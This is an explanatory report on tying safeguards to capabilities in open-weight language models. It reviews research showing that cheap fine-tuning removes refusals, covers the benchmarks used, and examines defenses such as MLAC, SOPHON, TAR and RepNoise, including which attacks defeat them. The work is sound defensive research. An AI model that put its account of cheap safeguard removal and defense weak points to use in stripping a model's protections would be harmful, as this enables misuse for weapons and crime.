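# Tying safeguards to capabilities in open-weight AI models and their derivatives

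## Why derivatives can lose safeguards and keep capabilities

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts text, and its behavior depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they fit the weights to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which takes most of the computing power and produces most of what the model can do. Post-training then uses much less data to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. "Safeguard" here means any property trained into a model that limits harmful use. Refusal is the most common safeguard, but a lack of hazardous knowledge, such as how to enhance viruses, also counts.

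Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known families. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's servers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, and its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October.

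A derivative is a model made from an existing one. People can make one by fine-tuning the existing model (training it further), merging it with another model by combining their weights, compressing it by storing its weights in fewer bits, or distilling it by training a second model on its outputs. A base model and its derivatives form a lineage, and a derivative without its safeguards is a stripped variant.

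A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter what users type and what the model answers, and can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can ship such filters along with open weights, but that users can trivially disable them. The filters are separate programs, so someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave them out. The developer also cannot take back a release. After evaluators found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

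*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to defenses that work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. One such defense, Safe LoRA, projects each update onto a set of directions taken from a safety-trained reference model (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026). A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this on its customers, but nobody can impose it on a person with a private copy. Any protection that constrains that person has to be in the weights before release.

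### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, each a prompt with the response the trainer wants. At every step, an algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of those responses, then adjusts the weights to make the responses more likely. The calculation is the same whether the response is a soup recipe or instructions for building a bomb. Harmful fine-tuning applies it to examples whose responses comply with harmful requests, or to texts that restore hazardous knowledge.

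Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual way around this, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, to a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds a product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. With these sizes, which come from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), training adjusts only the 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers in B and A, one for every 256 in W. The update can act along only eight directions, which is enough for many purposes. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three.

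The resources needed for fine-tuning have fallen further since. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, cite a combination of LoRA and lower-precision weights that reduced the memory needed fifteenfold. They argue more broadly that downloadable weights let people adapt a model without paying for pretraining. This helps a hospital that wants a model for a minority language, but it also helps someone who wants a variant without safeguards, because both start with the capabilities the model gained in pretraining.

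### Why refusals come off and ability stays

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known, though the models it tested are now several generations old. The researchers uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, paid less than $0.20, and got a model that complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They had no access to the model's weights, and the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first, also worked. Even harmless instruction datasets weakened the refusals, though less. The attacks used at most a hundred examples, while the developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning.

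Larger size did not protect models from losing their safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with LoRA for under $200 of computing, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports alongside several similar results. More recently, Hossain and colleagues searched over the settings of nine kinds of tampering and kept only derivatives that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general exam. Every model of seven to eight billion parameters without a special defense reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93.

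A few examples may be enough to undo safety training because that training acts mainly on the start of an answer, leaving an attacker only a handful of early token choices to reverse. A model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to provide the requested help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that current methods mostly change the probabilities of the first few tokens. Making refusal openings more likely brought a model without safety training to about the safety level of a safety-trained one.

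Other researchers studied where in the network refusal sits. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that the regions critical for safety in the Llama 2 chat models make up about 3% of the weights, and that deleting them destroys the safety but leaves the usefulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects similar later findings. One study traced over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons, and another found that a single neuron is enough to bypass the guardrails.

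*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation based on dataset size. It models training as data compression and derives a property it calls elasticity, meaning that under further fine-tuning, a model tends to keep the distribution it learned from the larger dataset and lose the one it learned from the smaller. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training.

These accounts are compatible, but they do not settle why safeguards are fragile. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that localized refusal in particular model families does not mean safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, from November 2026, still calls for deeper investigation of the fragility. For designers of defenses, though, it is fairly clear that ordinary safety training leaves refusal loosely attached to the rest of the model, and that a defense has to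 attach it more firmly or make it harder to change.

### Coupling, drawn on two axes

Each model can be placed as a point on a plot with harmfulness on the horizontal axis and general ability on the vertical axis. A good release is at the upper left, capable and harmless, and an attacker wants to move it to the upper right, where it is still capable but harmful. Starting from the released weights, an attacker with a given budget of data and computing can reach only some points on the plot, and the defender wants the upper right not to be one of them.

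An attacker can make a model with ordinary refusal training more harmful with almost no loss of general ability. A safeguard like that is separable. Coupling is a built-in link between the safeguard and the model's general ability, so that every way of removing the safeguard also makes the model less capable. More precisely, for a fixed attacker budget and each level of harmfulness, we take the most capable model the attacker can reach that is at least that harmful. The safeguard is separable if this model's ability stays near the release level as the required harmfulness rises, and coupled if it falls. A steeper fall means stronger coupling.

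Experiments don't show that curve directly, only the points that particular attacks reached, and a better attack may land above all of them. Measured coupling is therefore always an optimistic estimate for the defender. This is why researchers test defenses with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker chooses the training after seeing the defense.

A measure of tamper resistance means little without a measure of utility cost, which is the general ability a model loses when the developer adds a defense, before anyone attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the model with noise. No affordable amount of fine-tuning would make the result a capable assistant for anyone, including criminals.

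Attacks that remove safeguards can also damage capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues tuned their attacks for harmfulness alone, fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on their general exam. The resulting model scored as harmful but was probably of little use to someone planning a crime. They therefore adopted the limit of a 10% loss. That limit is a convention, and an attacker with a narrow purpose might accept a larger loss.

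*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defenses by which of the attacker's two needs they block. An anchoring defense tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from succeeding at all. It tries to keep the harmful loss high, so that the model keeps predicting harmful responses badly however long the attacker trains it. On the plot, the model does not move right. A self-destruction defense lets the harmful loss fall but makes the capability loss rise with it, so the model moves right and down. Strictly speaking, only self-destruction couples safeguards to capabilities. Anchoring keeps the model out of the upper right without that coupling, and some methods attempt both.

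An attacker's obvious response to anchoring is to train for longer or in a different way. If the model uses self-destruction instead, the attacker can mix ordinary data with the harmful data to try to preserve the model's ability, or try to rebuild it afterwards.

### The tests behind the two axes

For harmfulness, many of the experiments use StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it out of annoyance with inflated claims. One earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and when they tried it the answers were mostly vacuous. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, and a second language model grades each response:

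score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The grader scores "specific" and "convincing" from 1 to 5, and these scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A compliant answer with a 4 for specificity and a 5 for conviction gets (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. Refusals and gibberish both get 0. Across 17 jailbreak methods (prompts designed to get around refusals), the correlation between the graders' ranking and the human raters' ranking was 0.85 for one version of the grader and 0.90 for another.

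The score thus reflects both willingness to answer and a modest level of ability. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour and that moderately capable models can handle. This may explain why the damaged Qwen3-8B could still look dangerous. A high StrongREJECT score shows that the refusals are gone, but it is weak evidence that a model can help with anything difficult.

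*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supplies both attack data and test questions for experiments that remove safeguards by fine-tuning. It contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, 99,734 of them distinct, labeled for 14 categories of harm. Helpfulness was judged separately from harmlessness, so clear instructions for making methamphetamine count as both very helpful and very harmful. About 55% of the pairs are labeled unsafe, and annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time. In a typical experiment, such as that of Zloczower and colleagues, researchers fine-tune a model on unsafe pairs and then ask it held-out questions from the same collection. The answers in the first release came from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, and averaged 61 words, so training on such answers probably teaches a model to comply but adds little expertise.

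Safeguards that rely on a model lacking dangerous knowledge need another test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing gives a score of 25%. They count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues, who use the benchmark for their defense, count 3,668. To avoid publishing a manual for weapons, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that misuse would need, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together.

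Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU or its harder successor. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Those who study unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, commonly report MMLU scores alongside WMDP scores, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does. They hope unlearning will reduce a model's WMDP score to chance without changing its MMLU score.

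By 2024 the leading models were all scoring 86 to 87% on MMLU. In response, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test of 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most with ten options. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on the old test and 72.6% on the new one. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) also describes the original as too easy for state-of-the-art models. This ceiling is less of a concern for research on defenses, where most experiments use models of around eight billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41% on MMLU-Pro in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so its score could still drop substantially.

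The MMLU-Pro exam tests only a narrow part of what a model can do, but Hossain and colleagues give some reason to accept it as a proxy for the rest. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases. In the remaining minority of cases, an attacker could lower the model's exam score but keep an ability such as coding.

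### The attacker that defenses assume

Most of this research shares a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. The attacker has the full weights and chooses the data, the training objective, the algorithm and the number of steps. The defender can act only before release. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because with that much they could train their own model without safeguards.

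The assumption is reasonable, and it also sets an upper limit on what any defense could achieve. Chan and colleagues describe an early proof of concept by Henderson and others that aimed to make fine-tuning a model for a harmful task as hard as training one from random weights. If a defense achieved this, the attacker would gain nothing by downloading the model. The practical limit may be lower, since an attacker who finds one model's safeguards too hard to remove can switch to an undefended model of similar ability.

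Most tests have stayed far below either ceiling. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable attack budget. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that developers can rule out tampering after release. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make doing so sufficiently onerous.

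## Designers' experiments: training against simulated attackers

Ordinary safety training prepares a model to handle hostile questions, but it does not prepare the model for attackers who retrain it. One remedy is for the developer to simulate such attacks before release. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process from the adjusted weights.

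This makes a training procedure with one loop inside another. The inner loop is the imitation attack, usually a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The outer loop changes the weights that the developer will release, so that the imitated attacks end badly for the attacker. A model with no abilities at all would achieve that perfectly, so the outer loop must also keep the model good at ordinary work. If θ stands for the weights to release and attack(θ) for the weights an attacker ends up with, the developer's problem is

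minimize over θ: a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

D is a loss that is low when an attack goes badly, averaged over many sampled attacks. R is a loss that is low when the released model still performs its ordinary tasks. The constants a and b set how much each loss counts. The method reverses the usual aim of meta-learning, which is to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, because the developer wants starting weights that make one kind of task hard to learn.

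Three works developed this approach between 2022 and 2024, but their methods are no longer current. Outside tests with more varied and longer fine-tuning gave much less favorable results than the designers' own, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that evaluations of such defenses can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. CTRAP, a later self-destruction defense, still uses the technique of simulating a fine-tuning step.

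### Blocking one task in a very small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turned the aim mentioned earlier, that downloading the weights should gain an attacker nothing, into a measurement. Give an attacker n harmful examples and a fixed budget for trying out fine-tuning settings, and compare two starting points:

advantage(n) = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

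The advantage is zero or less for a perfectly blocked task. They also defined the advantage in terms of compute, as the amount the released weights save an attacker who wants to reach a given score, but left that version for future work. Their experiment therefore tests an attacker who is short of data, and provides little evidence about one who has plenty of data and is willing to train for a long time.

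They called the method meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Despite the paper's title, MLAC is an anchoring defense, because it is meant to reduce performance only on the harmful task.

The test used professional biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. The aim was to keep the model useful for recognizing occupation while blocking its use for recognizing gender, a stand-in for a government trying to pick out a minority from text. The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model that turns text into numerical features for a classifier and does not generate text. With the pronouns left in, even a randomly initialized network learned to recognize gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage. The researchers therefore made the blocked task harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" and "their".

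In the inner loop, MLAC fine-tunes the network and a gender classifier on top of it for up to 16 steps. MLAC also trains the classifier's starting weights and the attack's learning rate (the size of each training step) to make the simulated attack strong. In the outer loop, MLAC changes the network's weights to raise the gender loss of the attacked copies and lower the occupation loss. It repeats this 50,000 times.

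When a task has only two answers, the easiest way to raise the loss is to make the classifier answer "man" for every woman and "woman" for every man, but an attacker can then recover the information by swapping the labels. To close this loophole, the researchers fitted the best simple linear correction to each attacked copy's outputs before computing its loss, so that swapping the answers would not raise the loss. The correction improved the blocking only modestly.

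For the final test, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length and frozen layers. The search could tune these settings on the evaluation data, which favored the attacker. At every dataset size, the blocked model ended up about as good at identifying gender as a random network trained on the same examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older technique, which removes information from the features without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned, so the protection came from the simulation. The blocked model also learned occupations better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but it had an advantage because MLAC had already trained it on occupations.

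This is good evidence that starting weights with the desired property exist for one narrow task in one tiny model. Henderson and colleagues listed most of the cases left untested: larger models, related datasets that the defense had not seen, and attackers who train small added modules instead of the original weights. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, as do later methods in this line.

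### Image models that resist fine-tuning

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by predicting the noise in a picture and removing it. They call their aim "non-fine-tunable learning". A protected model should keep its performance in its original domain, and fine-tuning it in a restricted domain should take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

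SOPHON alternates between two kinds of update. A suppression update simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 50 steps on data sampled from the restricted domain. It adds up the copy's error after each step and changes the original weights to increase that total. The simulated attacks use learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth and batches of 50 to 250 images, and some reset the final layer. A reinforcement update is an ordinary training step on the original task. By default, SOPHON alternates them one for one, 800 times each.

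Much of the paper's technical contribution concerns the loss for the suppression update. A classifier normally trains on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct class has size 1 − p. In normal training p rises toward 1, so the updates shrink and training stabilizes. A defender who instead increases the loss drives p toward 0, so the gradient grows during training, and the loss has no upper limit. When Deng and colleagues tried this, some runs fluctuated and others ended in invalid numbers.

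They offer two replacement losses for classifiers. The first, −log(1 − p), also drives down p, the probability of the correct class, but its gradient for that class has size p and so shrinks as the model gets worse. The second drives the model toward giving every class the same probability. It needs no labels, which makes it less selective. On photographs of faces, it would suppress every classification task, while the first loss could block guessing a person's race and leave other tasks alone. For diffusion models, they push the predicted noise toward zero. None of more than 200 runs with the two classifier losses became unstable.

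In the main experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier on ten easy categories of photographs and restricted its use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles. After 5,000 fine-tuning steps, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the protected model reached 15.2%, where guessing gives 10%. A new network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection slightly reduced the model's accuracy in its original domain, from 99.6% to 96.2%. The diffusion model behaved similarly when the restricted domain was celebrity faces. Its error after fine-tuning was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

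The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on the attacker's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The default test attack used momentum, which applies one learning rate to all weights. Optimizers that adapt the rate for each weight, such as Adam, did better against SOPHON, and the model's accuracy was still rising when the test ended, so Deng and colleagues ran these attacks for 30 more passes through the data. The protected model reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, a similar optimizer, which is 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch. A third optimizer, Adagrad, averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32, so it presumably succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

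Deng and colleagues point out that this attack took about ten times as many passes through the data as training from scratch needed. That is a real burden for a small image classifier, which anyone can train from scratch anyway. It would be a weak deterrent for a large language model, because fine-tuning takes so much less compute than pretraining that ten times the fine-tuning compute may still be trivial. Another weakness is that Adam, the optimizer in the simulated attacks, was among those that eventually made progress. The simulated attacks ran for 50 steps, and an attacker who kept going with Adam did better than by training from scratch, though still clearly worse than by fine-tuning the unprotected model.

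### TAR: the same loops on an eight-billion-parameter model

MLAC inspired Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which they describe as adversarial training where the adversary changes the model's weights instead of its input. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to keep the model from answering questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, even after an attacker trains it on relevant texts.

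TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the safeguard is a form of unlearning called Random Mapping. As a model reads text, each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Random Mapping assigns every token in the vocabulary a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its hidden states on hazardous text point in the same directions as these vectors. Meanwhile, the model continues ordinary training on harmless text.

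Then the double loop starts. In the biosecurity version, each of 750 outer steps goes as follows:

1. Set aside a batch of hazardous biology text that the simulated attacks never train on.
2. Choose an attack and run it for 64 steps from the current weights. There are six attacks, which combine three recipes for the training data with two learning rates.
3. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, compute the defender's loss on the batch from step 1 and add its gradient to a running total.
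4. Return to the weights as they were before the attack, and compute the gradient of a second loss, the retain loss, on harmless text.
5. Change the weights against a weighted sum of the two gradients, in which the total from step 3 counts four times as much as the retain gradient.

Stopping each simulated attack at intervals saves a lot of computation, because each stop serves as a complete shorter attack. The training still took eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

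Step 5 hides the main mathematical shortcut. The defender needs to know how a small change in the released weights would alter the loss at the end of an attack. Suppose that the attack is a single plain step with learning rate α on the attacker's loss L, so that attack(θ) = θ − α∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the defender's loss with respect to θ is

(I − αH) ∇D(attack(θ))

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The term αH is there because moving the starting point also changes the step that the attacker takes. With 64 steps there are 64 such factors to multiply, for a model with eight billion weights. TAR drops the αH terms. It computes ∇D at the attacked weights and applies it, unchanged, to the weights from before the attack. This is the first-order approximation, and it amounts to a bet that a change which would hurt the attacker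 at the end of the attack will also hurt if the defender makes it at the beginning. SOPHON uses the same approximation, and Deng and colleagues concede that it may make the algorithm less accurate.

The retain loss in step 4 has two parts:

retain loss = language-modeling loss on harmless text + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the current model's hidden states on a harmless text x, and h₀(x) is the hidden states of the model just after the initial safeguard. The first part keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. The second penalizes any drift in how the model represents that text internally. In an early round of experiments, leaving out the second part lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, from 54.9% to 49.6% and made the model less resistant to attacks.

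That early round also tested the other components. Random Mapping alone lowered the biosecurity score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, to 27.3%, close to chance, but the score averaged 59.4% after attacks. A purchaser who tested the released model without attacking it could not have told it from a robust one. Adding the double loop reduced the average after attacks to 31.3%. With the double loop but not Random Mapping, the score was 47.3% before attacks and 46.9% after them, so the double loop needs the initial safeguard.

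### Why the defender's loss mattered

MLAC sets the defender's loss to the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy loss, so the defender gains whenever the attacker's loss rises. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, training diverged, as Deng and colleagues would have predicted. Tamirisa's group then capped the attacker's loss at the value it takes when the model gives every token the same probability. This stopped the divergence but did not produce a good defense. The attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few simulated steps but was low again for the rest of the attack, so the defense delayed the attacker by only a few steps.

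A likely reason is that a model can reach a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, which takes knowledge. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false exam knows the material, and reversing the answers makes them all correct. Henderson and colleagues had encountered the same problem with swapped gender labels. The analogy is loose because a language model has far more than two possible answers, but avoiding the correct next token still requires some information about which token that is.

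TAR uses entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability, where it equals log 128,256, or about 11.76. The model's predictions then contain no information about the right token, and the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76 on any text. The simulated attacker still trains on cross-entropy, but the defender now scores the result by its entropy. By the end of training, the entropy stayed high through all 64 simulated steps. Tamirisa and colleagues say that the goal is to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high level, and that raising only its starting value is not enough.

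They have no theorem for this, and the evidence is the shape of the loss curves, which extended well past the simulated attacks. In one early test, an attacker trained for 1,000 steps and its loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100. Against an ordinary unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where the knowledge usually returns. When the researchers compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulated attacks produced a longer plateau in the attacker's loss. This suggests that resisting longer attacks means more work for the defender, who has to simulate longer ones.

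### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In their August 2024 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The February 2025 version has "hundreds" instead of "thousands". They also called tamper resistance a tractable problem in the first version, but wrote in the later one that progress on it is possible.

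The change followed from errors the researchers found in their own work. On October 14, 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, their code repository, that the instruction-following part of their harmless training data was contaminated. They fixed the data, trained a new biosecurity model and asked others to evaluate that one. The revision notes in the current paper also list a bug in the random seed that shuffles the data, and say that the test attacks were shortened from 1,000 steps to 500. The first version had used 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. The final version uses up to 26 and averages three runs of each with different seeds. In its tests of hazardous knowledge, all the attacks are 500 steps long, so "hundreds" describes what the corrected experiments tested.

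The corrected attacks were at most half as long, yet they did more damage to nearly every defense. For a baseline that maximizes entropy on biology texts without any simulated attacker, the average WMDP score after attacks rose from 60.1% to 65.8%. TAR's average in biosecurity rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. The mix of attacks also changed, which confounds the comparison, but the first round of attacks was probably weaker than one would expect from its step counts.

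### What TAR achieved in its designers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues' final results for hazardous knowledge are below, as percentages. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions. The MMLU scores exclude subjects close to the restricted one.

| Domain | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, RMU after attacks |
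|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

On average, the attacks restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had removed but fairly little of what TAR had removed. No earlier published defense for a chat model had come close to this result against so many attacks. Adapted versions of TAR's two predecessors, MLAC and SOPHON, did worse in the same tests. MLAC left the model with a lower MMLU score than TAR did in every domain, and its WMDP score in biosecurity after attacks was 50.6%. SOPHON resisted attacks but destroyed the model's general abilities, leaving MMLU scores between 23% and 27%, about the level of random guessing.

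TAR causes a large loss of general ability. In biosecurity, the MMLU score fell by 12.6 points, about 30% of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing. This loss comes from protecting one domain and is present before any attack. A developer can choose a milder setting. In the early experiments, weighting the defender's loss equally with the retain loss, instead of four times as heavily, kept MMLU at 62.5%, but WMDP after attacks was 40.8%, compared with 31.3% at the stronger setting.

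Averaging over attacks also makes a defense look stronger than it is, because an attacker tries several attacks and keeps the best. An average of 35% could mean that every attack recovered a little knowledge, or that 20 of the 26 left the model guessing while six restored the knowledge completely, which would give 35.5%. The early version reported that TAR held the model near chance against nearly all attacks but failed against the two that used LoRA, a serious gap given how little compute LoRA needs. The attacks simulated during training had all updated the full set of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues supposed that future work could easily fix this by adding LoRA attacks to the simulation.

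They had some grounds for this. One attack that had broken earlier versions of the defense trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology. This attack brought the WMDP score to 63.9% when it was left out of the simulation, but only to 24.7% when it was included. Including it also lowered the average score over all attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%. But a defense that gains this much from training against a particular attack may be just as weak against the next one that its designers have not thought of. Of the 26 final attacks in biosecurity, 20 trained only on a biology dataset that the simulated attacks had also used, and just two used hazardous text that was entirely new to the defense.

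A released model should also remain useful to people who adapt it for harmless purposes. In another early experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its score on hazardous biology stayed at 24.0%. This is encouraging, but the learning rate was only a tenth of the lower of the two rates used in the simulated biosecurity attacks. An honest user who trained with more aggressive settings might find the model harder to adapt.

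TAR did much less for refusals. For these, the defender's loss trains the model to give a refusal a higher probability than a harmful answer, which does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. The researchers attacked the model by training it for ten passes on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then tried jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama chat model.

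TAR made the released model easier to jailbreak before any tampering. The same jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues say they gave little priority to behavior before tampering and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. With one such safeguard, Representation Rerouting, the jailbreaks succeeded 1.4% of the time before tampering and 84.8% after the same fine-tuning attacks.

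## Designers' experiments: removing harmful information from internal representations

Simulating attacks takes a lot of computing power, and the defense depends heavily on which attacks the developer thought to simulate. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to build a defense without simulating attacks. Their method, RepNoise, acts on the model's hidden states, also called activations, which are the only input later layers have for predicting the next token.

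Ordinary safety training seems to bypass harmful capabilities without removing them, so RepNoise tries to scramble the underlying activations to leave an attacker nothing useful to recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating the information a harmful task would need. Random Mapping, the initial safeguard in TAR, came a few months later and uses a similar idea.

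### The three terms of the loss

The training data are pairs. Each pair has one harmful question, an answer that complies and an answer that refuses. In simplified notation, the loss is

loss = L(harmless) + a × N(harmful) − b × log L(harmful)

L(harmless) is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, here the refusals, and keeping it low preserves the model's acceptable behavior. L(harmful) is the same loss on the compliant answers. Because it has a minus sign, training raises it, a technique called gradient ascent. This loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms, so Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm. N(harmful) measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise.

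The second and third terms skip the question's tokens, which both answers share. The model still has to recognize a harmful question to refuse it, so RepNoise scrambles only the model's representation of the answer.

To measure the distance from noise, RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two batches of vectors. One batch contains activations, and the other contains random vectors whose coordinates come from a bell curve. In its basic form,

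MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 × average k(a, n)

where a and a′ are activations, n and n′ are noise vectors, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If the activations form clusters, they resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, and the distance is large. If both batches have the same overall distribution, the terms cancel. The derivation of RepNoise actually calls for another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that requires the probability distribution of the activations, and a developer has only samples of them.

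RepNoise computes both the noise distance and the harmful loss at every layer. To compute the harmful loss at a given layer, it applies the model's final output step to that layer's activations, as if the network ended there. Without these per-layer terms, training could lower the loss by changing only the last few layers, leaving the earlier layers intact for an attacker. Rosati and colleagues checked this by freezing parts of the network while they added the defense. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference to the protection, but freezing the first ten layers eliminated it.

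### Why the attacker's gradient might have little to work with

As Zloczower and colleagues put the argument, noising makes the internal features that harmful fine-tuning would adjust less useful, so the gradient carries no usable signal. A single layer shows how this could work. Suppose that the layer multiplies its input activations z by a weight matrix W. For one token, the gradient for W is

e zᵀ

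where e is the error signal passed back from the output. Fine-tuning averages this product over many tokens. When z depends on the content of the answer, the products for similar content point in similar directions and add up to a useful change in W. When z is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with e, the products tend to cancel, and the attacker learns very little from this layer.

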